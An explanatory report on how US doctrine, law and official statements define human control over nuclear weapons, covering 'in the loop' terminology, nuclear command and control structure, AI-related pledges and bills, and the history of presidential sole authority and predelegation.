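# Human Control of US Nuclear Weapons: What Doctrine, Presidential Authority and Launch Procedures Require

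## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean, and what is nuclear command and control?

Senior US officers say that a human is, and always will be, "in the loop" when the United States uses nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for strategic nuclear forces, said the command would use artificial intelligence to speed up human decisions but keep a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command systems.

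The loop is the cycle in which a system senses something, a person or a machine decides what to do about it, and the system acts. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take the action until a person authorises it. A human is on the loop if the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. If humans are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

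A warship's air-defence gun can work in any of these ways. Guns of this type, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, use radar to find an incoming missile and aim at it faster than a sailor could. If the crew sets the gun to track the missile but fire only when an operator presses a button, the operator is in the loop. If the crew switches it to automatic, the gun fires by its own rules unless the operator stops it, and the operator is on the loop. The human is out of the loop if there is no operator or, in practice, if the engagement is over before the operator can notice a mistake and react, whatever controls the console has. The hardware is the same in each case. The difference is what happens if the operator does nothing, which is also a useful test for larger systems.

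The three labels became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, though engineers in simulation and machine learning also use "human in the loop" in looser senses. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued against what campaigners call killer robots. The political science blog Duck of Minerva credited the report with separating the three categories clearly. Two days after the report came out, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

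It would be natural to suppose that the directive is where the US government defines "in the loop". It isn't. Neither the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), nor its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains any of the three phrases. Both require instead that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both then sort weapons by who selects the target:

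- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon (the 2012 text has "human-supervised") belongs to the autonomous class, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

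A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026), on autonomous weapons, matches semi-autonomous weapons to the popular label "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to "out of the loop". The match is sensible, but it is the researchers' interpretation. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) attributes to the Department of Defense a 2012 definition under which an in-the-loop weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The 2012 directive does not contain those words. Its nearest equivalent, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, requires only that an operator has selected the target.

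"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a weaker standard than "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every context, and explains that the phrase requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. US policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets, though senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt from this review, including the ship's gun on automatic. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allows crews to use supervised autonomous weapons to defend their own vessel against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons do not select people as targets, and the 2023 text keeps a similar exemption. An officer who promises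 a human in the loop for nuclear weapons is therefore promising more than the Pentagon requires for weapons in general.

The general rule is changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would spell out what human judgment involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. A separate clause would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

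Neither version of Directive 3000.09 mentions nuclear weapons. Both cover weapons, and the 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes much of what matters in the nuclear case, such as the satellites that report a launch or the software that helps planners. The gun has one operator, who looks at one screen and presses one button. With nuclear weapons, different people handle the sensing, deciding and firing, often thousands of kilometres apart, and "a human in the loop" could refer to any of them.

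### The forces and the system that commands them

The United States has three kinds of strategic nuclear force, together called the triad. *JP 3-72*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2020 joint doctrine on nuclear operations, describes the strengths of each. Intercontinental ballistic missiles, kept continuously on alert in underground silos, can respond fastest. Submarines armed with ballistic missiles are the hardest for an enemy to find. Long-range bombers, which carry bombs and cruise missiles, are the most flexible. Fighter aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs form a smaller, non-strategic force.

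Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through the chain of command. This definition closely follows the official one in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors, command posts and communications that makes NC2 possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025), describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means.

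NC2 differs from the command of ordinary operations because the Joint Chiefs of Staff require both centralised control and centralised execution, a combination they call unique to nuclear forces. A commander in a conventional war usually receives an aim and some latitude in reaching it. In nuclear war, only the president can decide to use the weapons (officials say "employ"), and the system exists to carry that decision to the forces.

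The apparatus is large. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Official documents divide its work into five functions, for which Shanahan gives short definitions:

- Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events in the world. The Joint Chiefs place missile warning here.
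- Planning means developing and modifying the plans for nuclear employment.
- Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation about whether to employ the weapons.
- Force direction means implementing decisions, which include decisions to stop an operation or disable a weapon as well as to launch one.
- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of the forces.

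Shanahan lists these five functions under NC2, while the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon handbook assign the same five to NC3. The decision that people picture when they hear "in the loop" falls under one of these functions. A president making that decision depends on information from situation monitoring and on options that planners have prepared, perhaps years earlier.

The Department of Defense handbook describes four command posts that tie these functions together. The primary one is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which supports the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs every day. STRATCOM runs the Global Operations Center at its headquarters, Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. An attack could destroy both, so two kinds of aircraft serve as backups. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, is a flying command center for national leaders,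 and one is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, backs up STRATCOM's operations center, relays the president's orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centers, and can launch the land-based Minuteman III missiles if the crews on the ground cannot.

The Air Force has ordered a successor to the E-4B. The Navy's replacement for the E-6B will take over only its relay mission, the Congressional Research Service reports. In December 2025, the Air Force was still consulting industry about an aircraft for the E-6B's other missions.

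STRATCOM's commander is in charge of the land-based missiles, missile submarines and long-range bombers. The commander advises the president on nuclear options but does not decide whether to use the weapons. Since 2018 the commander has also led the NC3 enterprise, with responsibility for its operations, requirements and engineering. A separate headquarters, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, handles missile warning for North America.

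All of this comes from unclassified official documents, which describe who does what but give little detail about how, because the procedures a president uses to give the order are secret.

### Always and never

A nuclear command and control system must ensure that the weapons work whenever the president orders their use, even during a nuclear attack, and that they never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft, madness or a forged message. Scholars call this the always/never problem. The Department of Defense states both requirements without using that term. Its command system must ensure authorised employment and termination "under all threats and scenarios" and guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised access and against loss of control.

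The demands often conflict. A coded lock on a weapon stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew with a genuine order if the code does not arrive. The E-6B's ability to launch missiles from the air makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by destroying the launch centres, but it also adds another place from which somebody could launch, which needs its own safeguards. Some measures, such as better training and clearer messages, help meet both demands. Many others help with one but make the other harder to meet, so striking a balance means judging which failure is more likely or worse.

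Official documents use the term "positive control" for much of this, but they differ on its scope. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use it mainly for the "always" half, meaning the procedures, training, equipment and communications which ensure that forces receive the president's order and carry it out. They treat the prevention of unauthorised use under "surety", their word for the safety, security and control of the weapons. *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, a 2015 Air Force doctrine document in President and the Bomb's online collection on presidential launch authority, uses "positive control" more broadly. It calls for both a timely response to an order and procedures which ensure that the order is valid and authentic. In this broader sense, positive control means that nuclear forces act when, and only when, they receive a valid order from the proper authority.

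Positive control is narrower than human control. A crew that authenticates a message learns that the order came from the proper authority, but not whether the warning that prompted the order was true or whether anyone advised against it.

### Six steps from warning to launch

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the path that information has to travel, from sensors to the centres that correlate their data, from advisers to the president, from the president to the national command system, and from there to the weapons. For a president who learns of incoming missiles, that path has six steps. As with the gun, the test at each step is which person has to act before the next step can begin, and what happens if that person does nothing.

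1. **Warning.** Infrared satellites detect a launch, and ground radars add information and confirmation. Automated displays present the data, and staff check them by voice with the sensor sites.
2. **Assessment.** The commander of NORAD judges whether an attack on North America is under way. The Department of Defense looks for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, and it describes the assessment as a combination of sensor information and the commander's judgment.
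3. **Advice.** The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the commander of STRATCOM and others may brief the president and recommend a course. In an emergency they do so on a secure call, the decision conference.
4. **Decision.** The president orders a strike or does not. Here the official texts name one particular person whose authorisation the system requires.
5. **Transmission.** The order travels through the military command system to the forces as a short coded text, the Emergency Action Message.
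6. **Execution.** Crews in launch centres, submarines and bombers check that the message is authentic and carry it out.

The first two steps do not apply if the president considers using nuclear weapons before any enemy missile is in the air. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but only minutes if they mean to launch on warning of an attack.

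## What have US leaders said about human control, and what do the words commit them to?

US leaders have promised many times since 2022 that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The promises sound alike, but they cover different steps between warning and launch. Some cover only the president's decision. Others also cover the warning and advice that come before it, or the crews' work afterwards.

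### The promises in order

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that key states declare as policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In the Arms Control Association's record of such pledges, the earliest by the US government itself is a joint statement with two allies from the summer of 2022.

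In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July for a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members to do without the weapons. The three governments called their undertaking "Consistent with long-standing policy", in effect claiming that they already met the standard. They cited no earlier document setting out that policy, and their paper does not mention AI.

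The phrase "in the loop" appeared that October in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's main public statement of nuclear policy. The department promised that "in all cases" the United States would keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This promise closes a paragraph about preventing accidental and unauthorised launches and comes just after a passage on launching during an enemy attack, so "in all cases" seems to include launching under attack, when there is the least time to decide. The department expected that situation to be unusual, and wrote that the most plausible scenarios would allow time for full deliberation.

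At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials rejected limits on AI in their nuclear forces, according to The Washington Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, described the US position they rejected as a broad one, that autonomous systems should not be near any decision to launch. The United States also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" that year. This outcome document from a summit on military AI in South Korea repeats the wording of the 2022 working paper almost exactly.

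General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, spoke about the subject at least three times that year. In August he invited reporters to see for themselves that his headquarters had no WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He hoped that adversaries understood the danger of letting such a machine decide "without having humans in the loop". The Washington Times reported that US strategic forces "prohibit" the use of AI to authorise nuclear operations, but that is the newspaper's word, and the article does not identify a rule. In October Cotton told an intelligence conference that "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

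Some listeners took that speech to mean that Cotton wanted AI to make nuclear decisions. He denied it on 19 November at CSIS, in a conversation that U.S. Strategic Command published as *Modernizing the Whole Nuclear Enterprise* (2024). He said he wanted AI to help with planning and with data that his staff had no time to use. If a president asked how to carry out some aim, Cotton would rather offer options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

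Days before that conversation, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the position China had rejected in May, and that may be why they could agree on it. In December Congress added its own statement in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, which refers to "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions.

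TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes two Air Force generals who spoke about human control at a symposium that year. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the service's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, promised that "there will always be a human making the decision on whether to employ" a nuclear weapon, and that this human would be the president. Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, also insisted on a human in the loop, but he meant a different person, who would "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right", because nobody can trust a computer's output if its input data is corrupt.

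TWZ's reporter summed up the panel's view as that humans would always need to be "in or at least on the loop". None of the officers TWZ quotes says "on the loop", and Gebara and Neuman both said "in the loop". A system with a human on the loop acts unless somebody stops it, so the reporter's phrase would have been a striking concession if an officer had said it.

The second Trump administration has repeated the promise in two forms. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that it "remains the Department's policy" to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy of handing the decision to AI was under consideration (the story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*). In May, in a national report to the 2026 NPT review conference,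 the administration undertook to "retain" a human in the loop in every case for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The United States (2026) told the conference that it had held a side event to discuss the report. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome document, so it produced no common text on human control.

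Officials usually describe human control as something that already exists. They "maintain" it, "retain" it, or say that it "remains" policy. Their promise is therefore a factual claim about a system designed decades before the present interest in AI. That claim can be tested, but the public statements give little help because officials seldom identify the human they mean. Gebara does, but he names the person whose role nobody disputes.

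### The Pentagon, Anthropic and a hypothetical missile

The February 2026 statement came out during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude was then one of the few AI models available for classified work. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", and threatened to blacklist the company or compel it to cooperate.

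Part of the ill feeling came from a conversation about a nuclear attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what would happen if a missile were flying towards the United States and Claude could help shoot it down. According to a defence official, Amodei answered in effect that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

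The press accounts differ on the details too. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, which places it in early December and says Michael asked about hypersonic missiles. In the Washington Post's version, the meeting took place in January and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. Albergotti adds that Amodei, meeting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February, repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

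The US promises about using nuclear weapons do not cover this nuclear scenario, because American interceptors carry no nuclear warhead. The relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, which sets a looser standard of "appropriate" human judgment. If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides did not disagree about whether a machine could help fire the interceptors.

If a company lets the Pentagon use a model for all lawful purposes, only the law and the department's policies limit that use, so it is important to know what US leaders' promises about human control forbid.

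### What the wordings cover

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data into a written assessment that a large attack is under way and the first warheads will land in 20 minutes. The president accepts it and orders a strike. Officers authenticate the order, and crews carry it out by hand. Either nobody reviews the assessment before it reaches the president, or an officer reads it to the president over a secure line but has no time to compare it with the sensor data.

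| Statement | Words that set its scope | Satisfied if nobody reviews the assessment? | Satisfied if an officer passes it on unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | No | Doubtful |
| Posture review by the U.S. Department of Defense, 2022 | the same, with a human "in the loop" | No | Doubtful |
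| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use" | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution" | Yes | Yes |
| Gebara, 2025 | "the decision on whether to employ" | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | "all decisions on whether to employ" | Yes | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing" | No | Probably |

Statements about the decision are the easiest to satisfy, because they require only that the president, rather than a machine, makes it. Biden and Xi spoke of "control", which could reasonably be read to require more, since a president who relies entirely on a machine to know what is happening has little control. Neither government has publicly adopted that reading. The Arms Control Association finds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Russia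 has gone further and opposed the use of terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Section 1638 instead concerns what happens after the president has decided, and in this case people carried out all of those steps. If a false assessment leads to a genuine order and crews carry it out correctly, that is fully consistent with the section's clause on human action.

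The two texts from 2022 are the most demanding. They require a person to take part in producing an assessment that an attack is under way, because the assessment informs the president's decision and it is hard to think of anything more critical to it. Whether the officer on the secure line meets this requirement depends on what "involvement" and "in the loop" mean. The officer is enough if a person need only handle the information on its way to the president, but not if the terms require someone who could have noticed an error and stopped it, because reading a text aloud does not test it.

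The wording of the 2026 report falls in between. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, it omits the words "all actions critical to". Promising a human for "informing" the president's decisions still rules out a process with no human involvement, but one officer at one point might now be enough, whereas the earlier text called for a human in each critical action. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy, and no official seems to have announced a change.

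Planning raises the same difficulty as warning. If software drafts the options that Cotton hoped to offer in minutes, the president still chooses, but from a list that a machine helped to write. The statements about the decision allow this without conditions. The 2022 statements require a human in the loop for the drafting, at least if the drafting counts as critical. Cotton told CSIS that he did not want a machine to present forces to the president, and said he had written an authoritative document on what his command may and may not do with AI.

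The word "executing" is harder to apply to Neuman's plans for communications. He would like AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces that launch. He argued that a human operator could not do this, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and the operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. Choosing the route is arguably critical to executing the order. A person could approve each choice, which would formally put a human in the loop, but by Neuman's own account that person could not judge whether the choice was good.

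The posture review and the 2026 report also cover decisions to end nuclear use, which most of the other statements leave out. Cotton told CSIS that nuclear officers have to know when to stop as well as when to shoot. Read literally, the promise oddly rules out a device that halts a strike by itself as well as one that starts a strike.

Paul Dean, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argued in the Washington Post's story that keeping a human in the decision-making loop is not enough, and that the question is how far AI will affect what that human decides. Cotton, the head of STRATCOM, had made a similar point in October 2024, in the same speech in which he promised a human decision. He called for research into the risks of AI, including its "indirect integration" into nuclear decision-making, so he evidently did not think that leaving the final choice to a person solved the problem.

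### What the statements bind

None of the international statements is a treaty. The working paper's three sponsors offered it to a conference as a list of practices that others might endorse. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control but set up no way to check whether either side maintained it. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether the United States or China has taken any steps in line with their statement. The leaders of both countries and Russia agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which would be a natural place to define "human control".

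A posture review directs the department that issues it, but a later administration can write a new policy. Remarks by officers carry less weight. Cotton and Gebara could describe the policy and give instructions that followed it within their own organisations, but they could not bind a president. The best evidence that the policy will last is that two administrations of different parties, which agreed on little else, have both repeated it.

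Unlike the other statements, Section 1638 was enacted by Congress, on 23 December 2024. Its operative sentence, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to a section on nuclear employment strategy, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways in which AI might do so: through the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of positive human action. The clause on messages is a useful addition because a convincing forgery could set off a launch that no president had ordered, and statements about the president's decision do not cover how crews would recognise a forgery.

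Yet the sentence does not instruct anyone to act, require any official to certify that a system complies, or attach a penalty or condition on spending. A president who automated part of the launch process would be acting against Congress's declared policy, but it is hard to identify a command in the sentence that the president would have broken. In practice, members of Congress can hold officials to the policy in hearings or cite it when they write a stricter law.

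Section 1638 uses the word "should" for AI in nuclear command systems, but Congress has written a prohibition for other technology in the same systems. A provision of a 2017 act, which appears as a note to the same section of the U.S. Code, says the secretary of defense "may not procure" systems for the nuclear mission, including NC3, that depend on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The secretary also had to certify to Congress whether the department was using any such equipment. A waiver lasts one year at most, and to grant it the secretary must certify that safeguards are in place and that the department is removing the equipment.

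### Bills to ban a launch by AI

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, tried to replace that "should" with a ban. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI.

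The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act would ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Republicans on the committee accepted the ban as part of a longer text on military AI that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Its inclusion suggests that committee members did not think existing law already contained such a ban.

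The ban would be firmer than Section 1638 but in one respect narrower. It would stop a machine from making the decision, which rules out a real WOPR, but it would still allow the machine-written threat assessment, because there the president decides. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, an earlier step than the launch decision. The committee left out the targeting ban, the Arms Control Association reported.

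A clause in a committee's draft is not legally binding. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on both the House version and the committee's draft. The ban will become law only if the final text includes the clause and is enacted.

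## Who may order the use of nuclear weapons, and has it always been the president alone?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated US doctrine in 2020: "Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons." Advisers, commanders and allies may make recommendations, but they have no vote. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) summarises for Congress the secret guidance that President Biden gave military planners. According to the report, the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The report also repeats, almost word for word, the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

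Sole authority means that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and that the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. The policy began as a way to restrain the armed forces, but critics today mostly worry about the lack of restraint on the president.

The Congressional Research Service calls the authority "inherent" in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 history for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks it rests largely on policy tradition, with the constitutional role as its usual legal support. Her account explains more, because the president is also commander in chief of conventional forces, yet officers make most of the decisions about using their weapons. The constitutional role allows presidents to keep the nuclear decision but does not require them to, and from 1956 they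 delegated part of it to their commanders. In 1962, President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason why the president should have the decision and that "History had given him this power," according to the record of their conversation.

### A restraint on the military

President Truman did not order the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the way a president would have to order a nuclear strike today. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, drafted the directive, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. The army's deputy chief of staff sent it to the air commander, General Carl Spaatz, on 25 July 1945. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and others "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The directive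 therefore covered the bombing of Nagasaki without further approval from Truman.

Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his, while Groves described the president's part as "noninterference". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, sides mostly with Groves. In his account, Truman gave no positive order, but he knew that the military would use at least one bomb and favoured the plan as he understood it. It is unclear whether he knew that a second would follow so soon. Truman was on the loop in early August 1945 rather than in it, because the bombings would go ahead unless he stopped them.

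That changed on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and Marshall wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". From then on, no bomb would be dropped unless the president approved it. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, so Truman had a diplomatic reason to pause. He also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. Knight-Boyle suggests that Truman wanted control partly because the planners had left him out, but her evidence is mainly the defensive tone of his memoirs.

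For the next few years Truman controlled the use of the bombs by controlling who had them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of them to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the president, and allowed the president to have weapons delivered to the armed forces. Wellerstein points out that the act does not specify who may order their use, but officials soon spoke as if it reserved that decision for the president. In November 1950 Truman alarmed America's allies by telling reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration", and the White House followed with a statement that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". That statement dates from the Korean episode, not from 1946 as Knight-Boyle has it. A 1951 State Department paper also claimed that the president had the power "by statute".

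Possession mattered so much because the early bombs had no locks. Anyone who had one could set it off.

In 1948, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the military pressed hard for possession of atomic weapons. Wellerstein (2025), in a book on Truman and the bomb, writes that nearly three years after Hiroshima it was still unsettled who could order their use. That May, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall asked who would give the order and through what channels. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs might give it themselves, or that the decision might be left to the president or another official.

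In July, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to hand over the stockpile. He argued that split control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that troops had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. These arguments concerned the "always" half of the always/never problem, but Truman was concerned with the "never" half. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Now he told the assembled officials that "this isn't a military weapon", because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he refused the request.

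The National Security Council answered Royall's question that September in a paper known as NSC-30, the first official document to set down the president's sole authority. In a war, the "decision as to the employment of atomic weapons" was the president's to make "when he considers such decision to be required". This gave the decision to the president rather than the Joint Chiefs and let him judge when to make it.

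NSC-30 called for the military to plan for atomic war and made no promise of restraint. It said the Soviets should never doubt that America might wage such a war. It opposed deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances to use the weapons, because nobody could foresee how a war would begin. "A prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster," it said. Eight years later President Eisenhower began deciding in advance how the weapons could be used.

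In dealings with allies, too, presidents used sole authority to protect their freedom to act. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain had each promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent, so at the time of Hiroshima the president did not, on paper, have sole authority. The 1946 act ended both nuclear cooperation with Britain and the agreement. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee came to Washington in December 1950 to ask for a written promise of consultation, Truman would put in writing only his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. Later commitments went a little further but were conditional. A 1958 agreement on weapons based in Britain made consultation depend on the circumstances at the time, and in 1962 the United States told its NATO allies that it would consult them "if time permits".

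Knight-Boyle sees this as a change in the purpose of sole authority. Truman took the decision away from the military to prevent needless use of the bomb. By 1951, his officials were defending his "freedom to order" its use. Today, the usual argument for sole authority is that one person can respond to an attack faster than several.

### Permission in advance

If only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy may escape retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications. This was a serious danger in the mid-1950s, when the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to send an order from the White House to its forces. Eisenhower responded with predelegation, in which a president gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances.

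In February 1956, President Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed "a flock of enemy bombers" about to attack. Would the commander not use every weapon he had, Eisenhower asked. In March the council added a sentence to the country's basic security policy saying that the president would determine any authorisation to use nuclear weapons "given in advance". Eisenhower gave the first such authorisation on 19 April, allowing air-defence forces to fire nuclear weapons at enemy bombers attacking US territory.

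He soon wanted something broader. Guidelines of May 1957 were the basis, according to Burr, for detailed instructions to commanders that Eisenhower approved in late 1959. William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a research centre that presses the government to release secret documents, and Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published most of the text. It allowed senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers) and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons without asking first if they had no time or no means to reach the president. The instructions listed the attacks that would justify this:

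- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack by missiles or aircraft on a "major U.S. force"
- a "major assault" by Soviet or Chinese forces on foreign territory that major US forces occupied
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

According to the National Security Archive, in the last case the secretary of defense or the top commanders could order retaliation if they could not reach the president or a successor. This permission lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or whoever was acting as president.

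Eisenhower worried about how officers would interpret the instructions. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to see the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. In November 1959 Eisenhower sent Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to make sure the commanders agreed on what the text meant. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, worried about allied governments, which he expected to find out and then try to restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

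The text still left a lot to an officer's judgment, including what made an assault or a force "major". Most of the listed attacks did not have to be nuclear. Burr gives the example of Soviet-bloc armies overrunning US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, in which case the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. There may have been tighter limits that are still secret. Censors removed the entire "operational limitations" section from the published version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the copy of the instructions meant for the head of Strategic Air Command.

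In a memo of 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left in place the instructions that made this possible.

The permission may also have spread further down than Eisenhower intended. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told reporters during the Carter presidency that some field commanders as junior as majors had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. In his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that the admiral in charge of the Pacific had passed his authority on to subordinates, and that communications between Hawaii and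 Washington failed for part of nearly every day. If so, commanders in the Pacific were routinely unable to reach the president, and the main limit on their use of nuclear weapons was the requirement of an actual attack. The declassified documents support Ellsberg's claim that the scheme existed, but not his claim that it extended to majors. They do show that by 1968 the senior commanders had arrangements for passing their "personal authority" to someone else if they were unavailable.

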